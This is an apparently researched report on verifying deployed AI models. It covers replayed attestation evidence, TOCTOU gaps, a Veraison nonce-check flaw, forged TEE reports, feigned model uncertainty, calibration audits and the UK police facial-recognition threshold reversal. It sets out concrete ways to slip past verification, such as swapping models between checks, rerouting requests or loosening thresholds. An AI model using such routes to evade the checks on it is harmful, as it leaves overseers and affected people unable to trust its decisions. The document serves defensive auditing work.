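The tests missed this because the replayed proofs came from earlier windows. As Akgul and colleagues explain, those proofs failed because t had changed.

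The controller could send a new nonce with each request, require it in the public statement, and accept it only once. Song includes nonces from both the customer and the provider in the public statement, so a stored answer doesn't match a new request. In Sable, Solberg uses the customer's nonce to derive the random choices in the reply. A door controller that receives a continuous stream of decisions may not make individual requests. It could instead record which windows it has acted on and reject a second "allow" for any of them. Each door would also need its own identifier in the statement, because separate controllers wouldn't have each other's records.

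### Abstentions without a decision proof

When the system abstains, as it does in 18% of windows at the reported coverage, it skips the C4 proof to save time. The controller therefore has no evidence that the confidence in those windows was below the threshold.

In the ten-case example, a dishonest sensor could abstain on all ten people, and no check would reveal that five of them scored above 0.80. The sensor wouldn't need to change the threshold or the model hash, so both could be correct. At a door, abstaining can keep out people who are entitled to enter, even though leaving the door shut seems safe. It also sends every case to a guard, whom an insider may be able to persuade. A lender could exploit the same gap to turn applicants away by pretending to be uncertain.

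The obvious remedy is to require C4 for abstentions too. If the reported times are right, this would add only 11 to 19 milliseconds per window on the laptop. If a proof instead takes several seconds, skipping C4 for abstentions saves more time, and operators will be reluctant to give that up.

Without these proofs, a controller could look for unusually frequent abstentions, and ZK-SenseLM already logs repeated abstentions for review. But moving objects, lost data and jamming raised the abstention rate by 6 to 11 percentage points in the tests, so an operator who falsely abstained on a few selected people would be hard to distinguish from one with a noisy radio signal.

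### Registering an old model again

Akgul and colleagues write that older models fail C2 "unless re-registered". This exception is useful when a new release turns out to be faulty, but it also lets anyone who can write to the register make an old model pass with a valid proof. The proof's public statement has no register version or expiry date, so a controller with last month's register would also accept last month's model.

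The audit log could help someone discover this later, but its entries omit the threshold. Each entry includes the time, place, action, confidence, model hash and window, and records the size of the proof instead of the proof itself. Suppose someone registers a threshold of 0.60 for one night and restores 0.80 in the morning. An investigator might notice an "allow" with a confidence of 0.66, but couldn't tell from the entry whether the sensor had broken the rule or the registrar had changed it. Adding the threshold and the register's version number to each entry would show which had happened.

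## Replayed, incomplete and forged evidence, 2020 to 2026

Most ways of checking a deployed model share some of ZK-SenseLM's gaps. Genuine evidence can mislead a verifier if it is out of date or doesn't cover the part of the system that someone changed. An attacker who obtains a signing key can produce reports that pass every check, whatever model is running.

### Nonces, timestamps and time windows

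*RFC 9334* (2023), a general design for attestation from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), describes three ways to judge the age of evidence.

With a timestamp, the machine signs the current time together with its evidence. The verifier accepts the evidence only if

verifier's time now − time in the evidence < L

where L is the age limit. The machine needs a clock that its owner can't alter, and many trusted execution environments don't contain one. The two clocks must also roughly agree. Suppose a verifier wants nothing older than 30 seconds, but its clock and the machine's may differ by 5 seconds. It has to set L to 35 seconds, or it would reject some honest machines. A machine whose clock runs 5 seconds fast could then pass with evidence that is really up to 40 seconds old.

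With a nonce, only the verifier needs a clock. The verifier records when it sent the random number, and any signed evidence containing that number must have been signed later. Each check requires a live exchange, and the verifier must store each nonce until the answer arrives. The draft standard *Freshness for Remote Attestation in Certificate Management Protocols* (Tschofenig, Brockhaus and colleagues, 2026) describes nonces as the common method in current attestation technology.

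Evidence bound to a time window carries a label for that period, as ZK-SenseLM's proofs do. Many verifiers can check the same label without contacting the machine, but everyone has to agree on how long each window lasts and when it starts. In the IETF's version, a central service broadcasts a new label for each period, so only that service needs a clock. Verifiers should accept the last few labels, because a new one may reach some machines late.

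| Method | What it requires | When old evidence can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamp | A clock that the operator can't alter, in step with the verifier's | Until it reaches the age limit, or longer if someone resets the clock |
| Nonce | A live exchange for each check | When the machine measured the model long before it signed the nonce |
| Time window | An agreed length, and either matching clocks or a broadcast label | Until the window closes, or longer if an attacker delays the next label |

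The problem in the nonce row can affect the other methods too. A server might hash its weights when it starts at 9:00 and sign a nonce at 17:00, so the new signature covers a hash that is eight hours old. The IETF makes the signer responsible for ensuring that such values are still correct. The server can also report how long ago it computed the hash, and the verifier can add this to the time since it sent the nonce. But the verifier then has to trust the server's figure.

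A device that loses its connection can't receive nonces. *A TEE-Based Architecture for Confidential and Dependable Process Attestation in Authorship Verification* (Condrey, 2026) proposes a workaround for software that checks whether a person really typed a document. The device starts from the verifier's last nonce and runs a chain of deliberately slow calculations, mixing the latest keystrokes into each one. Each calculation needs the previous result, so a cheat can't produce a day's evidence in a few minutes.

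### How a longer window helps an attacker

Suppose an operator wants to run last year's model on a server that can hold only one model at a time. Loading a model takes 70 seconds. The operator loads the approved model, obtains evidence, then loads the old model and answers customers with it. Before the evidence expires, the operator has to reload the approved model to obtain more. If the verifier accepts evidence for W seconds, the old model can run for

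W − 2 × 70

seconds in each cycle.

| Window | Time the old model can run in each window | Share of the window |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | None | 0% |
| 5 minutes | 2 min 40 s | 53% |
| 1 hour | 57 min 40 s | 96% |
| 24 hours | 23 h 57 min 40 s | 99.8% |

The server can't answer requests while it loads a model, so it would be unavailable almost half the time with a 5-minute window, but only 4% of the time with a 1-hour window.

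A short window gives much less protection when the model is small. ZK-SenseLM's model is at most 80 megabytes, so a sensor could swap versions in a fraction of a second. An operator with a second server could also keep the old model running there, unless the evidence includes a key that identifies the server that answers.

Honest operators have good reason to want longer windows, because producing evidence takes time and energy. The IETF notes that reusing evidence is especially valuable on devices with little power. Even the shortest window leaves some risk, because the machine's state can change immediately after it produces the evidence.

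### A verifier that ignored the nonce

A nonce is useful only if the verifier compares the returned nonce with the one it sent. *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes* (Sokolov, 2026) found that part of Veraison, a widely used open-source verifier, didn't make this comparison. Veraison has a separate module, called a scheme, for each kind of hardware report. Sokolov tested a scheme for the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that stores and signs measurements.

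Veraison sends a nonce for each check, and the chip includes it in the signed report. The scheme checked the signature and compared the measurements with their reference values, but it never read the nonce in the report, so old reports passed. Veraison's result also repeated the nonce that Veraison had sent, so anyone reading the result could reasonably assume that the scheme had compared that nonce with the one in the report.

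An operator that had switched to an older model could therefore keep passing verification by resending one saved report until someone changed the chip's key or the reference values.

Sokolov then read the code of four other schemes. A second TPM scheme also failed to compare the nonce, but the three schemes for Arm and AMD platforms did compare it.

The fix adds one line of code that makes the report's nonce available to Veraison's rules, and a short rule that rejects the report if its nonce doesn't match the current session's. The rule has to convert both nonces to the same text format first, or it would reject some valid reports. With the fix, the same report passed in the session it was made for and failed in a new one.

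Sokolov told Veraison's maintainers about this on 28 June 2026. In July a contributor submitted a change that makes the nonce available and adds tests for replay, and a maintainer approved it. The change doesn't include the rule that compares the nonces, so whoever runs the verifier may still have to add it.

Sokolov used a software imitation of the chip and didn't run the second TPM scheme. The imitation has little effect on the main finding, because the mistake is in the verifier, which would treat a real chip's report the same way.

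### Changes between checks

Even when the verifier compares the nonce, a report describes the machine only at the moment of measurement. An insider could run an old model all day, restore the approved one before the evening check, and pass with a genuine report. Security researchers call this the time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) problem.

*On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation* (De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon, 2020) examines the time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) problem in the small processors inside sensors and meters. Malware on an electricity meter, for example, could falsify readings and then restore the original program just before a check.

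Checking more often helps, but it takes up much of the processor's time. A typical processor of this kind needs about half a second to check 4 kilobytes of program. To be sure of catching malware that needed an eighth of a second to do its work, the processor would have to spend almost 80% of its time on checks.

De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon propose RATA, a design that records when the program last changed. When anything writes to program memory, a small circuit updates a record that no software can edit. Each attestation covers this record. Malware can't hide by erasing itself, because the erasure also updates the record.

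One version of RATA records the time from a secure clock. The verifier compares this with the time of the last update it authorised, and a later time reveals an unauthorised change. The other version is for devices without a clock, and it records the verifier's own challenge, a random value that works like a nonce:

1. On Monday the verifier sends challenge A. This is the first check since someone installed the program, so the circuit records A.
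2. On Tuesday the verifier sends B. Nothing has changed, so the record is still A.
3. On Wednesday malware alters the program and then restores it.
4. On Thursday the verifier sends C. The circuit has seen a write since the last check, so it replaces A with C.

The program is correct on Thursday, but the record shows that something changed it after Tuesday's check. This works only if the device confirms that each challenge comes from the verifier. Otherwise the malware could resend A itself and make the record look untouched.

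RATA also updates the record whenever the device restarts, so the record alone doesn't show whether a power cut or an attack caused the update. RATA covers only program memory, so someone could change a threshold in data memory without leaving a trace. De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon also exclude attackers who tamper with the hardware.

These processors have about 64 kilobytes of memory, far too little for most AI models. But an AI server could use the same idea if trusted software recorded every time the server loaded new weights or changed the threshold, and each report covered the latest entry. A proof for every decision also avoids the problem, because it checks the calculation that produced the decision.

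*TOCTOU Resilient Attestation for IoT Networks (Full Version)* (Frolikov, Prapty and Kim, 2025) describes TRAIN, a system that addresses a further gap in networks, where a verifier may check devices at different times. Suppose the verifier checks device A at 12:00 and device B at 12:10. If an attacker takes over device A at 12:05, both reports are correct when made, but the verifier wrongly concludes at 12:10 that both devices are sound.

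TRAIN makes all the devices measure themselves at almost the same moment. Those with clocks start at a set time, and those without use their position in the network to work out when to start. TRAIN uses either RATA or CASU to deal with changes between checks. CASU blocks every change to the program except an authorised update. TRAIN also gives the check priority over other software, so malware can't delay it.

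An AI operator with many servers could cheat in a similar way. If a verifier checked the servers one at a time, the operator could load the approved model on each server just before its check and run the old model on the others.

### What a hash of the weights omits

A recent report can still omit whatever the attacker changed. Each of the following can change without altering the hash of the main weights.

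| Omitted part | How changing it could loosen the system | What the evidence should also cover |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter | Makes the model overconfident or less likely to refuse | The adapter's own hash |
| System prompt | Removes an instruction to refuse certain requests | A hash of the full prompt |
| Routing between models | Sends some requests to a weaker model | The routing rules and the hash of the model that answered |
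| Sampling settings | Makes the model choose unlikely words more often | The settings |
| Threshold in a configuration file | Lets the system act on less certain cases | The threshold and the direction of the comparison |

Routing is easy to overlook because every server's report can be correct even when requests go to the wrong model. For example, a bank's supplier could run two registered models and quietly send loan applications to the smaller one. The bank can detect this only if the register specifies which model should handle loans and the evidence identifies the model that handled each application.

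*Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* explains that to repeat an answer, an auditor would also need the sampling settings and the state of the random number generator when the answer began. Even then, small differences in floating-point arithmetic could change the result.

Alimohammadi, Şahin and colleagues (2026), in *rApp/xApp Attestation*, tested what a check of running software can miss. They built a prototype check for apps that help control mobile phone networks, for example by steering traffic. The network controller sends an app a random value, and the app hashes it together with its own executable code. The controller does the same calculation on a reference copy and compares the results. For an app of about 10 megabytes, this took less than 40 milliseconds.

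| Change to the running app | Result |
|---|---|
| Altered existing code | Detected |
| Added new executable code | Detected |
| Changed something outside the measured code | Not detected |

The prototype does not measure writable memory because its contents often change for legitimate reasons, so the controller has nothing fixed to compare them with. Programs normally load model weights and thresholds as data, so a check like this would probably miss changes to both. Alimohammadi and colleagues acknowledge that the correct state of an app that uses AI is especially hard to define, since its memory and settings may change as it works. One solution would be to load the weights and thresholds into a separate area that then becomes read-only, and to measure that area too.

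The app also calculates its own hash, without any special hardware. A compromised app might therefore keep a clean copy of its code and hash that instead. Alimohammadi and colleagues concede that such checks have a weak root of trust and suggest adding secure hardware for the most critical functions.

A report may not cover the model even if it seems to. The experiment in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* used a placeholder for the model's hash that had no link to any model file. To simulate a swapped model, the experimenter put a different digest in the chip's register, and the verifier detected the change. If an operator used the same arrangement with a real model, someone could replace the model file, leave the digest unchanged and still pass verification. The paper states this limitation and suggests using Linux's existing system for measuring files to include the real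 model. Sokolov's Veraison test also used placeholders, measuring short labels such as "firmware-v1" instead of real software.

### Forged hardware reports

Hardware reports are trustworthy only if nobody can extract or misuse the key that signs them. An attacker with that key can answer any nonce immediately and put any model hash in the report. Several physical attacks published in 2024 and 2025 made such forgery possible on some hardware.

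In December 2024, researchers published an attack on AMD's SEV-SNP that they said let them fake attestation reports, according to ITPro's *Researchers claim an AMD security flaw could let hackers access encrypted data*. AMD's *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing* rates the flaw as medium severity. An attacker needed physical access, very high software privileges on a machine with non-standard memory, or control over firmware updates.

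In October 2025, Intel (2025) responded to WireTap and Battering RAM, two physical attacks on SGX. Both required direct access to the hardware and could expose the keys that sign SGX's reports. Later that month, researchers extended WireTap to newer servers in an attack called TEE.fail. SecurityWeek reported that it could extract keys from Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP. An attacker could use stolen attestation keys to undermine the protection of NVIDIA's graphics processors and run AI workloads without any isolation. Schneier (2025) notes in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that TEE.fail also requires control of the operating system's kernel.

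Intel and AMD both replied that their products were never meant to withstand such attacks. Intel said its memory encryption gives only limited protection against someone with physical access, and it decided not to issue a CVE, the standard public identifier for a security flaw. Intel took the same position in *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) likewise calls physical attacks out of scope and announces no fix. However, AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists fixes from December 2025 for another flaw that required physical access, even though AMD considered that flaw out of scope too.

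Schneier objects that these protections are supposed to guard against physical access. The objection is convincing when the operator is the suspected attacker. A burglar would struggle to get into a guarded data centre, but an operator that owns its servers already has physical access and controls their operating systems. An operator that rents its servers would need help from the cloud company, which has the physical access.

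Intel advises anyone who relies on these reports to find out how well the machines are physically protected. Owners can help by showing which machines' certificates they hold, so a verifier could accept reports only from listed machines in a particular data centre. This helps against outsiders but does little if the data centre's owner is cheating. Apple's requirement for two roots of trust helps only if the roots are independent. In TEE.fail, keys stolen from one company's processor weakened the protection of another company's chips.

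Forging a report doesn't always require physical access. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* reports that in April 2026 researchers disclosed a flaw that let a malicious cloud host forge AMD's reports using only software. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* describes what appears to be the same flaw, says that exploiting it requires administrator privileges, and lists AMD's released and planned fixes. An operator could decline a fix or reinstall the vulnerable firmware, so a verifier must also require a minimum version of the firmware that produces the reports.

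## What must be certified before a model is registered

Fresh, complete and genuine evidence shows only that the deployed model is the registered one. If the registrar approved a bad model, every check will pass while that model is running. The check is therefore only as useful as the examination before registration, just as a signed statement about a model's properties is only as reliable as the reviewer's tests.

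### Artificial doubt

Rabanser and colleagues showed that a lender can turn chosen people away by feigning uncertainty, without changing the threshold. It can train the model to give correct answers about them, but with confidence scores too low to act on.

An accuracy test won't reveal this, because the answers don't change. In five experiments, overall accuracy changed by at most 0.1 percentage points. Proving that each answer came from the committed weights doesn't help either, because those weights do produce the low scores. A proof that the operator trained the model properly might help, but Rabanser and colleagues consider such proofs infeasible except for simple models.

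### Calibration error

Their defence relies on calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Of the cases to which a well-calibrated model gives a confidence of 0.80, it gets about 80% right. To measure calibration, an auditor takes test cases with known answers, sorts them into bins by confidence, and calculates

calibration error = sum over all bins of (n / N) × |accuracy − confidence|

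where n is the number of cases in the bin, N is the total number of cases, and the accuracy and average confidence are those of the bin.

Suppose a lender's model handles 1,000 applications with a threshold of 0.80. It gives 800 of them a confidence of 0.95 and gets 760 right, which is 95%. It gives the other 200 a confidence of 0.65 and gets 130 right, which is 65%. Confidence matches accuracy in both groups, so the calibration error is zero.

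The lender now trains the model to report lower confidence on 100 of the applicants it had scored with high confidence. The model's confidence on these applicants drops to 0.65, though it is still right about 95 of them. The lower bin now has 300 cases, and the model is right about 225 of them, or 75%, which is 0.10 above its confidence. The bin holds 30% of all cases, so the calibration error is 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.03. Overall accuracy stays at 89%.

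### Proving calibration without revealing the model

An operator could simply lie about its model's scores, so Rabanser and colleagues put the calculation inside a zero-knowledge proof:

1. The operator commits to the model and proves what it outputs for every case in a reference dataset.
2. The operator proves which bin each case belongs to. The proof adds up the cases, confidences and right answers in each bin, and keeps the totals hidden.
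3. The operator proves that the gap in every bin is below a public limit. The auditor learns only whether the model passed.

They tested the idea by creating doubt about one group in each of five datasets.

| Model's task | Group it was trained to doubt | Calibration error before | Calibration error after | Gap in the targeted bin | Time to prove the whole reference set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
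| Classify artificial data points | One region of the data | 0.033 | 0.091 | 0.37 | 14 seconds |
| Classify small photos | Willow trees | 0.066 | 0.182 | 0.58 | Under 39 days |
| Estimate age from a photo | White men | 0.067 | 0.173 | 0.33 | 18 days |
| Predict loan repayment | Under-35s with low credit scores seeking home improvement loans | 0.009 | 0.029 | 0.11 | 63 minutes |
| Predict income | Married people in professional jobs | 0.011 | 0.023 | 0.09 | 2 hours |

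The last column shows the reported time per case multiplied by the number of cases. The times are for a laptop, and the two for photos are estimates. An hour or two is acceptable for a proof that the operator makes once per version. Eighteen days would be a serious obstacle for a company that updates its model every week, and the age model's proof would also require sending about 6 terabytes.

The limit needs to apply to each bin because an overall limit can miss large errors in particular bins. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an auditor might tolerate an overall calibration error of 0.01 to 0.03, because no real model is perfectly calibrated. The manipulated loan and income models would both have passed an overall limit of 0.03, even though the gaps in their targeted bins were 0.11 and 0.09. However, the study doesn't report how often an unmanipulated model would fail a particular limit,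 so an auditor would have to measure how much calibration error is normal for similar models before setting one.

An operator could create milder doubt to avoid detection. In the loan experiment, the mildest version reduced the gap to 0.04. But the group's scores then overlapped heavily with everyone else's, so a threshold that rejected the group would also have rejected many other people.

A model can also fail because of ordinary poor calibration. Rabanser and colleagues therefore treat a failure as a reason to investigate, not as proof of cheating. A registrar can reasonably postpone registration in either case.

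### People missing from the reference data

The test can't measure the model's confidence about people who aren't in the reference data. As Rabanser and colleagues removed more of the targeted group from the data, the manipulation became much harder to detect. With the whole group gone, the model still looked slightly underconfident, probably because the training had also affected similar cases just outside the group.

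It therefore matters who supplies the data. The auditor can collect it, which costs more but prevents the operator from choosing easy cases. The operator can supply it more cheaply, but then the auditor has to trust that it is representative. Rabanser and colleagues suggest letting the operator supply it for quality control where nobody suspects cheating.

Including the group may not be enough if the auditor measures calibration only for everyone together. Suppose a bin with a confidence of 0.65 contains 200 people, and the model is right about 95% of 100 of them and 35% of the other 100. The bin's accuracy is 65%, so the gap between its confidence and accuracy is zero, even though the confidence is far too low for half of these people and far too high for the rest. An auditor concerned about a particular group should calculate that group's calibration error separately.

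### Would the test catch an overconfident model?

Rabanser and colleagues designed the test to detect artificial doubt, but a looser model is overconfident instead. The formula uses the size of each gap but not its direction, so in principle it also detects overconfidence. Whether the model fails the test depends on where the overconfident cases fall.

Suppose the lender's model becomes overconfident about 100 of the 200 applicants in the lower bin. Its confidence for them is now 0.95, but it is still right about only 65 of them.

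| | Original model | Doubts 100 more people | Overconfident about 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases with a confidence of 0.95 | 800, of which 760 right | 700, of which 665 right | 900, of which 825 right |
| Cases with a confidence of 0.65 | 200, of which 130 right | 300, of which 225 right | 100, of which 65 right |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Largest gap in a bin | 0 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
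| Coverage | 80% | 70% | 90% |
| Selective risk | 5% | 5% | 8.3% |

Both changes produce the same calibration error, but a limit of 0.05 per bin would catch only the artificial doubt, because the overconfident cases fall into a large bin of mostly correct answers that dilutes their effect. Overconfidence is more dangerous for anyone who relies on the decisions, since it raises the error rate among decided cases by two thirds. It shows up immediately in coverage and selective risk.

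Good calibration doesn't guarantee a low selective risk. A model that was right on 89% of 1,000 applications and gave each one a confidence of 0.89 would have a calibration error of zero. At a threshold of 0.80, it would still decide every application and get 11% wrong.

What such a model lacks is a useful ranking. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compare real models with an ideal one that ranks every right answer above every wrong one. If a is the model's accuracy on all cases and c is its coverage, the ideal accuracy on the decided cases is

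1 if c ≤ a, and a / c if c > a

The lender's original model has an accuracy of 89%, so with a perfect ranking it could decide 80% of cases without error. In fact, it gets 5% of those cases wrong.

Developers often improve calibration by rescaling the scores, for example by changing the temperature, but this rarely changes the order of the cases. At a given coverage, the model therefore decides almost the same cases and makes almost the same errors. Rabanser and Papernot found that only methods that reordered the cases brought a meaningful improvement. They also identify data shift, where the cases in use differ from those in the tests, as a separate source of error. A registrar should therefore record the coverage and selective risk measured at the registered threshold, and the kind of data the auditor used.

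### Certificates that apply to one dataset

These measurements are only as trustworthy as the audit that produced them. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) showed that a model certified at over 99% accuracy could score under 30% on fresh data from the same distribution. The cryptography worked correctly, but it proved a result about one dataset, and an auditor wants to know how the model will treat people outside that dataset.

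Luck and colleagues reviewed nine published certification schemes and judged six to be at least partly vulnerable. Three of the six prove accuracy: zkCNN, ezDPS and a scheme for decision trees. Their papers don't specify when the operator first sees the test data, and they suggest using public datasets, which an operator could already have seen. Confidential-PROFITT and P2NIA certify fairness using data that comes from the operator. Confidential-DPproof certifies that training protected people's privacy, but the operator chooses the training data.

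OATH and FairProof keep checking fairness after deployment. OATH tests it on customers' real requests, and FairProof issues a fairness certificate with each answer. In the accuracy test by Kang and colleagues, the operator commits to its model before the customer reveals the test set. Both sides pay a deposit, and the operator loses its deposit if it can't prove the accuracy it promised. Even these three schemes give no formal guarantee about cases they don't check.

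### Fix the model first, then choose the data

The remedy that Luck and colleagues propose is to test the model on data that is independent of both the model and its training data. They achieve this through the order of the steps:

1. The operator commits to the model.
2. The auditor draws n cases at random from the population that matters and reveals them to the operator.
3. The operator proves in zero knowledge that the committed model's error rate on these cases is at most t + δ, where t is the target and δ is a margin for chance.

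The operator can't adapt the model to the test, because it can't change the model after seeing the data. If the true error rate is at most t, the model will almost certainly pass. If it passes, the true error rate is almost certainly at most t + 2δ. The chance that either statement fails is no more than

2 × e^(−2nδ²)

With 10,000 test cases and a margin of 0.02, the chance that the measured error rate differs from the true rate by more than the margin is at most about 0.0007. For a target of 5%, the model passes if it gets at most 7% of the test cases wrong, and the auditor can then be confident that its true error rate is at most 9%. Halving the margin to 0.01 lowers that 9% limit to 7%, but takes four times as many cases for the same confidence.

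For selective risk, n should count only the cases that the model decides. At 80% coverage, the auditor would need to draw about 12,500 cases to get 10,000 decisions. The operator should also commit to the threshold and temperature at the start, before it sees the test data. Otherwise, it could pick values that happened to look good on those cases.

Luck and colleagues also apply their method to demographic parity, which compares how often the model gives two groups a favourable answer. The guarantee depends on the size of the smaller group, so small groups are harder to test. With a margin of 0.02, the auditor needs about 10,400 people from the smaller group to reduce the chance of a mistake to 0.001. The young loan applicants in the earlier experiment made up 2.16% of the data, so a random sample would need about 480,000 people to include that many of them. Sampling the group separately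 would be much easier.

The same order of steps would strengthen the calibration test, with the auditor withholding the reference dataset until the operator has committed to the model. Rabanser and colleagues recognise the value of data that the operator hasn't seen, but their protocol treats the reference dataset as public from the start.

### Keeping the test data secret

Once the auditor reveals the test data, the operator can use it to prepare the next version. The auditor therefore needs new data for every audit, which is expensive if the model changes often. Luck and colleagues mention two alternatives: testing continuously on customers' requests and keeping the data hidden even during the audit. They leave open how to certify properties that no test dataset can measure, such as whether training protected privacy.

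*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth et al., 2025) uses a trusted execution environment to keep the data hidden. The operator uploads its encrypted model, and the auditor uploads the encrypted test data and test program. The environment runs the test and publishes only the overall result, so neither side sees the other's files. It also adds a signed entry to a transparency log, tying the result to the hashes of the model, test program and data. Later, each answer a customer receives can include evidence that it came from the model in that entry.

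The prototype showed that the mechanism works, but it used well-known public benchmarks, so it didn't test the benefit of keeping the data secret. It ran on ordinary processors and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $0.12 on an unprotected graphics processor. Schnabl and colleagues expect that protected graphics processors could reduce the overhead to about five times. Someone who can forge an attestation can also forge an audit, so the result also depends on the hardware maker.

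Because of memory limits, the experiments used a compressed copy of Llama 3.1. It scored 51.4% on a test of general knowledge, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model, although much of the difference came from answers that the software couldn't read. The design can certify that one file is a compressed copy of another, so an operator can have the compressed version audited and serve the uncompressed one. Auditing the version that will run is safer, because the same threshold may not suit both.

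### A model's size

*Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) showed that a proof about private weights doesn't establish how much computation the operator performed to produce an answer.

Rollback protection still works here, because the operator is bound to the weights it committed to and can't replace them between the answer and the proof. The proof system is sound, and the result doesn't apply to public weights or to weights that someone has compared with a trusted reference. But the operator can choose what it commits to at the beginning, and the registrar is responsible for examining that choice.

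A record of measured accuracy remains valid however much computation the model needs. But if a price or a regulation depends on the model's size, the registrar shouldn't accept the operator's figure based on a proof alone, and someone has to inspect the weights.

### What the registration record should contain

| Entry | Reason |
|---|---|
| A hash or commitment for every part that will run, including adapters and any compressed or rounded version | The compressed model that Schnabl and colleagues tested didn't match the original's score |
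| The threshold, the direction of the comparison and the temperature | Each can change which cases the system decides, even with the same weights |
| Coverage and selective risk at that threshold | A well-calibrated model can still make many errors, and a limit on each bin can miss overconfidence |
| Calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, and the limit | Artificial doubt leaves accuracy and selective risk almost unchanged |
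| Separate results for groups at risk of unfair treatment | Opposite errors can cancel out within a bin |
| The number of test cases, in total and for each group | 10,000 cases can leave the true error rate 4 percentage points above the target, and small groups need separate samples |
| Hashes of the test data and test program, and who supplied the data | They show which test produced the result, and whether the operator could have chosen easy cases |
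| When the operator committed to the model, and when it first saw the test data | Luck and colleagues' guarantee holds only if the commitment came first |
| Where and when the auditor collected the data | Rabanser and Papernot found that data shift adds errors of its own |
| A version number and an expiry date | Hashes have no order, and an old record would otherwise stay valid |

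## Who may change the registered version or threshold, 2024 to 2026

Someone can later edit even a thorough registration record. A binding check compares each decision with the current entry in the register, so it enforces whatever the registrar last wrote. If the registrar lowers a threshold from 0.90 to 0.80, the check starts accepting decisions made at 0.80 and rejecting those still made at 0.90.

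### The British police threshold

British police can compare a picture of an unknown suspect, such as a security camera image, with about 19 million custody photos in the Police National Database. The software gives each photo a similarity score and lists those above a threshold. Police run about 25,000 searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). A trained user and then an investigating officer look at the results, which count as intelligence, not evidence.

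The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, asked the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, to test the software for bias. The first findings date from March 2024, according to *Police*, a minister's written answer to Parliament (Jones, 2026).

In September 2024, UK police chiefs learned that their facial recognition software was more likely to suggest a wrong match when the picture showed a woman, a Black person or someone aged 40 or under. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by Wilding and Boffey, describes what followed, using documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the country's forces. The council ordered a higher match threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. The share of searches that gave a possible match fell from 56% to 14%, or from 14,000 to 3,500 a month at 25,000 monthly searches.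 Forces complained that they were getting too few leads, and the council reversed the order the next month.

Ministers first heard of the bias in October 2024, according to Jones. The public learned of it in December 2025, when the Home Office published the laboratory's report. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, had found out only the week before. The ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) calls this disappointing, given its "regular engagement" with the Home Office and the police.

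### What the laboratory measured

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes a test that searched for 401 volunteers in a collection of about 180,000 custody photos. In 3,513 searches, the collection also held a photo of the volunteer, which the software should have found. In another 3,914, it held no photo of the volunteer, so anyone the software listed was a wrong match.

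| Threshold | Right person found | Wrong match, everyone | Wrong match, Black women | Wrong match, Black men | Wrong match, white women | Wrong match, white men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 6.2% | 3.2% | 1.6% |
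| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 26.8% | 14.9% | 8.4% |

At a threshold of 0.80, searches for Black women gave wrong matches almost 100 times as often as searches for white women. The ratio is uncertain because searches for white women gave so few wrong matches, but the gap is far too large to be chance. The people harmed are already in the database and are usually of the same sex and ethnicity as the person in the picture.

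At the stricter setting of 0.90, the software also missed some groups more than others. It found 99% of the Asian men it should have found, but only 83% of the Black men.

These figures can also be used to estimate how many of the leads police lost were correct. Suppose 15% of the people police search for are in the database. At the laboratory's rates, a threshold of 0.70 would give a possible match in about 43% of searches. The match would be right in 15% of all searches and wrong in 28%. Raising the threshold to 0.90 would reduce possible matches to 14% of searches, nearly all of them right, so police would lose two thirds of their leads but very few correct ones.

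The high threshold may perform worse in real searches than in the laboratory. The volunteers' photos were mostly sharp, while police often have only a blurred frame, which can lower the score of a true match. The real database is also about 100 times larger, so it contains more lookalikes. No combination of the laboratory's rates from 0.70 to 0.90 produces a fall as steep as 56% to 14%. Either the police had been using a threshold below 0.70, or the rates in their searches differ from the laboratory's.

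Outsiders can't tell which, because the Home Office and the police chiefs refuse to disclose the threshold. The Home Office says that, at the police's setting, the software found the right person in over 99% of searches where a correct match was possible. If that refers to the laboratory's results, the threshold is probably 0.80 or lower. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a vendor's summary of the police inspectorate's figures, reports 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, with a possible match in 74%, well above the earlier 56%. The threshold may have fallen further, or the pictures or the way of counting may have changed. Police thresholds can be discussed publicly. The laboratory named 0.6 as a setting with equitable results for NEC's NeoFace, another system that police use, according to Computer Weekly.

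### The arguments for and against the reversal

The police chiefs objected to the higher threshold's "significant negative impact on operational effectiveness", but didn't dispute that it reduced bias. DESIblitz quotes the council's lead for the database as saying that the council restored the old threshold "to best protect the public from those who could cause harm". This is a serious argument if the lost leads included real suspects, and the laboratory's tests can't rule that out.

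The Home Office relies on human review. It argues that the algorithm never makes a decision, since officers check every result and look for other evidence. The police reissued their training and guidance after learning of the bias. By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches.

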